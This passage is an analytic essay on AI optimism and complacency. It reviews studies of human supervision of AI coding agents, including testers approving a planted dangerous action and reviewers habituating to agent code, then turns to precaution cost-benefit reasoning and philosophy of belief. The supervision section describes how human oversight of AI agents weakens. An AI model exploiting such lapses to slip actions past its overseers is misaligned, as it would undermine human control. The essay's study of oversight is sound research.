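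People who watch over reliable machines tend to become less attentive. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post about AI coding tools, cites a flight-simulation experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 1999. Some participants had an automated aid that usually warned them of problems but sometimes failed to. They missed 41% of the problems, whereas people with no aid missed 3%. The post also says that Norman Mackworth found around 1950 that people watching for rare signals get markedly worse within the first half hour. Mackworth's result shows that monotony can reduce attention even when nobody has offered any reassurance.

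Warnings of extinction have also been criticized, for distracting people from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which remained the bigger worry. So people do not seem to have a fixed amount of concern to divide among AI's dangers. But the experiments measured what people said they were worried about after reading a few headlines, and people can stay worried about a risk while doing less about it.

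### How people supervise AI agents

By 2026 there was direct evidence from people supervising AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) described a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. The agent asked for permission before taking certain actions, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

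The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, and they were not risking their own files. Anthropic was also promoting an automatic replacement for these permission requests, so it had an interest in showing that people are bad at handling them. The result is still striking, but about 83% of testers approved a dangerous action early in a session, so a growing sense of safety during the session can't be the main reason they failed. The later decline could come from trust, but boredom or tiredness would produce the same pattern.

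Two studies of code review followed people over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed software changes proposed by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. They did not become more lenient towards human programmers, and the agents' proposals did not get shorter. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date. Better AI models are therefore less likely to explain the whole trend, although only 65% of the reviewers followed the pattern.

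Neither result shows that reviewers were approving bad code. They may have learned which mistakes an agent tends to make, or learned to give it tasks it does well, and the length of a proposal is a poor measure of its quality. Reviews also took much longer to arrive over time. *Habituation at the Gate* suggests that a growing workload was part of the problem, and overworked reviewers may approve too much even if they don't feel safe.

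Experienced users still pay attention when they give an AI agent more freedom. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that newer users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, in which people let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

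That is plausible, but the interruptions are only modest evidence of vigilance. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing approval, and needs to interrupt it only after they stop approving each step. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, and they also did so because Claude was slow or stuck. Anthropic had data only on its own products, and did not measure whether experienced users caught more of the errors that mattered.

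### Researchers and governments

The evidence on supervision is most relevant to AI companies, whose staff now rely on AI agents for much of their programming and a growing share of their research. They are experienced users too, and probably prone to the same habits. But the supervisors in these studies had spent hours or months with agents that nearly always behaved well. None of the studies gave people an optimistic argument and measured what precautions they took afterwards. The evidence therefore supports the worry that well-behaved AI systems make people careless more than it supports von Wendt's worry about an organisation called AI Optimism. A pessimist who approves hundreds of harmless requests might become as inattentive as an optimist.

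The findings apply less well to governments. An official deciding whether to require safety tests is making a single considered decision rather than approving one request after another, and people may be more careful with decisions like that. Anthropic found that users rejected only 3% of Claude Code's individual permission requests but 39% of its overall plans, though they may have rejected many of those plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Officials also answer to voters and companies. Von Wendt's suspicion that optimism shaped Germany's position on the AI Act could be right, but a wish to protect German AI companies would explain that position at least as well.

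## When lost vigilance is a good reason and when it is a fallacy

Even if optimism makes some companies and officials less careful, this does harm only if the precautions they drop were worth the effort. Doctors stopped routinely vaccinating children against smallpox once the disease was gone, and people don't generally regard that as complacency.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution is any costly step that makes a disaster less likely or less severe, such as testing an AI model for longer before releasing it. One way to decide whether to take a precaution is to compare the loss it prevents on average with its cost:

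take the precaution if *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability of disaster without the precaution, *r* is the share of that risk the precaution removes, *L* is the loss if disaster happens, and *c* is the cost of the precaution, in the same units as the loss. A hypothetical precaution that costs 2 units and halves the risk of losing 1,000 breaks even when *p* is 2 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 0.4%. If the probability of disaster is 1%, the precaution saves 5 units on average, so someone can accept Belrose and Pope's estimate and still want it. If the probability is 0.1%, the precaution saves only 0.5 units on average, which is less than it costs.

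*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Jones (2025), does a similar calculation in dollars. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it. Jones's fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The weak point is *r*, because nobody knows how much of the risk from AI a given amount of spending would remove.

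The rule also applies to publicising a claim. Suppose an optimistic essay leads people to drop the precaution with probability *d*. They save its cost but lose its protection, so the expected gain from publishing is:

*d* × (*c* − *p* × *r* × *L*)

With the same illustrative numbers, this comes to −3*d* if the probability of disaster is 1%, and +1.5*d* if it is 0.1%. Evidence about how people behave helps to estimate *d*, which affects how much good or harm the essay does. Whether it does good or harm depends on *p*, which optimists and their critics disagree about. Von Wendt thought his case against AI optimism was "largely independent" of how hard the problem is, but anyone who says that lost vigilance does harm is assuming that the risk is above the break-even point.

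Von Wendt could correctly reply that the break-even point here is below Belrose and Pope's own 1%. But then readers who drop the precaution are making a mistake, since a 1% risk is no reason to drop it. Authors can make this mistake less common by spelling out what a 1% risk still justifies. The formula also leaves out other effects of publishing, such as giving critics a chance to find errors in the argument.

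### Calling the loss unlimited

Calling the loss of humanity's whole future infinite is a poor way to avoid the dispute about *p*. If the loss were infinite, any probability above zero would justify the precaution, and the optimists could be right about nearly everything and still do harm by saying so. But the same reasoning would justify any sacrifice to guard against any barely possible catastrophe. It would also make it impossible to choose between precautions, because removing half the risk and removing a millionth of it would both have infinite value.

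In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued for believing in God on the grounds that a believer risks something finite for a chance of eternal happiness. In *The Will To Believe*, the American philosopher William James imagined a letter from the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect, offering infinite happiness to anyone who accepted him. James told his audience that the reasoning would be the same as Pascal's but would persuade none of them.

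A precaution might also cause a catastrophe. A long pause in AI research, for instance, might give the lead to the least careful developers. A philosophy student's *Final paper for PHIL321* quotes Manson's 2002 argument that a possible catastrophe cannot compel anyone to adopt a remedy unless they know the remedy won't lead to catastrophe too.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object to a related argument that, because future generations matter, people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk of extinction. They argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on this, and don't need to, because standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Treating the loss as very large but finite is enough to justify a lot of caution, and it still allows evidence about the risk to change the answer.

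### The chance that the argument is wrong

There is a better reason for someone who finds the optimists convincing to stay cautious, which is that convincing arguments sometimes turn out to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe, it is really the probability if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the argument being sound, the overall probability is:

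P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a reader gives Belrose and Pope's argument for a 1% risk a 90% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 30% without it. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. If the argument had supported an estimate of 0.1%, the overall risk would still be about 3.1%, so the precaution that wasn't worth taking at 0.1% clearly is at 3.1%.

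These inputs are invented too, and the 30% affects the result most. Replacing it with 5% lowers the first result from 3.9% to 1.4%. The calculation may also count the same doubt twice. Unlike a calculation in a safety report, a person's estimate can fully allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind it, and Belrose and Pope may have made that allowance before settling on 1%. Readers who have less confidence in the argument than they do still have to make their own allowance.

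Ord and colleagues give an example from physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it could destroy the Earth. Its safety report relied partly on the fact that natural collisions of the same kind had been happening for ages without destroying the Earth or the Moon. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. People would always find that their own planet had survived, even if planets like it rarely did. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion was still supported even though experts had missed a flaw in it.

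The correction also lowers very high estimates. Someone whose argument implies a 99% chance of disaster should come down to about 92% on the same assumptions. Accepting the correction doesn't mean avoiding everything that might conceivably end the world. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that this would cause a catastrophe, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. With AI, researchers have described specific ways disaster could happen, so there is no such reason to expect the risks to cancel.

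All of this is reasoning from evidence. Expert arguments would fail just as often even if optimism made everybody more careful.

### How people come to believe that something is safe

In 1877 the English mathematician William Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief*, described a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner knew the ship was old and had often needed repairs, and he worried that he ought to pay for an overhaul. He talked himself out of his doubts, watched with a light heart as it left, and collected the insurance when it sank. Clifford held him guilty of the passengers' deaths. He would have thought the owner just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because the wrong lay in "how he got" the belief that it was safe, not in the belief itself.

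By this standard, an AI executive who pushes doubts aside because a delay would be expensive is at fault even if AI turns out to be easy to control. Someone who reached the 1% estimate by patiently examining the evidence isn't at fault, even if the estimate is far too low. The same standard applies to pessimists. In Clifford's second example, a group of agitators publicly accuse their neighbours of stealing children without making a fair inquiry, and Clifford thinks they would be no less guilty if the accusations later proved true. But a fault in how someone formed a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. The shipowner's self-deception is a good reason to ignore his opinion and inspect the ship, but the ship could still be sound.

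Clifford also considered an owner who is certain that the ship is sound but has it examined anyway. He approved of the examination, but he doubted that anyone with a strong belief, or even a wish to believe, could investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. His doubt seems a better version of the complacency objection than von Wendt's, because it applies even to optimists who keep running every test. Committed pessimists would have the same trouble investigating fairly. Ord and colleagues suggest dividing the work between a team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a team of devil's advocates who try to demonstrate it, with repeated rounds of criticism between them.

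James thought Clifford was too afraid of being wrong. People want to find truths as well as avoid errors, and James saw no proof that "dupery through hope" is so much worse than "dupery through fear". But he allowed people to go beyond the evidence only when they face a momentous choice that they can't avoid and that evidence can't settle. That exception gives little support to anyone who wants to use hope or fear to decide whether AI is easy to control. Companies and governments have to act, but they can act on a probability while researchers collect more evidence.

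James's other exception is more useful here. He described a train full of brave passengers that a few robbers can loot because each passenger expects to resist alone. If the passengers believed that everyone would rise together, each of them would, and nobody would try to rob trains. Belief may also affect whether AI is safe. Researchers who believe that alignment is achievable may do the work that achieves it, while companies that believe AI is already safe may make it less safe.

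The effects of a belief can therefore be evidence about a forecast. Beliefs don't change whether training tends to break up hidden aims, but they can change what people do, which partly determines whether AI kills everyone. In the earlier example, the probability of a disaster falls from 1% to 0.5% if people take the precaution. A forecaster who announces 0.5% and thereby persuades everyone to drop the precaution raises the probability back to 1%, twice the forecast.

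### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that accepting a scientific hypothesis requires a moral judgement. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about the problem in those terms. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

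Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, answered that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. The evidence that a polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for inoculating a pet monkey but not a child, so a scientist can't give one verdict that suits both uses. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide. Belrose and Pope did this when they gave a figure of 1%, but their title, *AI is easy to control*, is the kind of verdict he warned against.

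Jeffrey also showed that acting on a hypothesis doesn't require believing it. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates defends looking for knowledge against the suspicion that it can't be found. Jeffrey assigned knowledge a value of 1,000 "for amusement" and calculated that the search would be rational even with a 0.001 chance of success. He described this kind of faith as a commitment to a line of action. Similarly, people can take precautions against an unlikely disaster without convincing themselves that it is likely.

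Rudner had expected Jeffrey's answer, and said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability, which again requires judging whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey denied that scientists had to accept that hypothesis either. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, took Rudner's side, using studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Different experts looked at the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of cancers. Calling too many doubtful slides cancerous may cause needless regulation, and calling too few may leave the public unprotected. Experts make this choice before they have any probability to report. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, adds that attaching an estimate of uncertainty only pushes the judgement back a step, because somebody must decide whether that estimate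 is good enough.

AI researchers make similar choices when they decide whether a model's false answer was a lie or a mistake. Philosophers still disagree about how far such judgements should enter the science. MacGillivray (2019) argues that they belong in a structured analysis of the decision rather than informally in experts' risk assessments. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's argument but argues that scientists who advise policymakers can't avoid value judgements. At the least, auditors who count doubtful answers as lies for safety's sake should say so. Otherwise a government that adds its own margin of safety will allow for the same doubt twice.

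Even Douglas says that values have no direct place in an argument about what is true, and that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument. High stakes can be a good reason to demand more evidence before calling an AI system safe, but they can't turn a 1% risk into a 10% risk.

### Uncertainty is not safety

Optimists have a fallacy of their own, which Scott Alexander named in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. They reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a technology as radical as AI, that extinction is only one distant possibility among many, and that society should "take the plunge". Alexander's phrase "Therefore, it'll be fine" summarizes Cowen's argument rather than quoting it. Cowen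 may have meant only that long arguments about an unpredictable future deserve little trust. That is reasonable, but it supports a low estimate of the risk no more than a high one.

Alexander gives the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and that uncertainty would be little reason to feel safe. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, but this wouldn't show that the chance of their killing everyone is 1%, because the items may not be equally likely. Past experience can also be used to argue for either danger or safety. A hundred major inventions have not wiped out humanity, but Alexander counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor.

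Alexander put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. He also wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This is doubtful for the same reason as the list of a hundred, since it divides the possibilities into two and assumes both are equally likely. Belrose and Pope don't commit the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, because they gave specific reasons for thinking AI is controllable.

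### Four examples

"If people think AI is easy to control, they will stop testing it, so it must be hard to control." This argument is an appeal to consequences, which is a fallacy even if people really would stop testing.

Someone who thinks AI is probably easy to control can still argue for continuing to test it without pretending to be more worried than they are. They can argue that tests cost little compared with what we could lose. This reasoning is sound if the tests reduce the risk enough to justify their cost.

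The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy is the argument that, since nobody knows whether AI will be easy to control, there is no reason to delay it. Ignorance of the risk isn't a good reason to go ahead without delay, though there may be others.

"If companies think AI is easy to control, they will test it less, so a disaster is more likely than the optimists estimate." This resembles the first sentence, but it can be a good argument because it is about a disaster that testing might prevent. It needs evidence that companies would test less and that the optimists had not already allowed for this.
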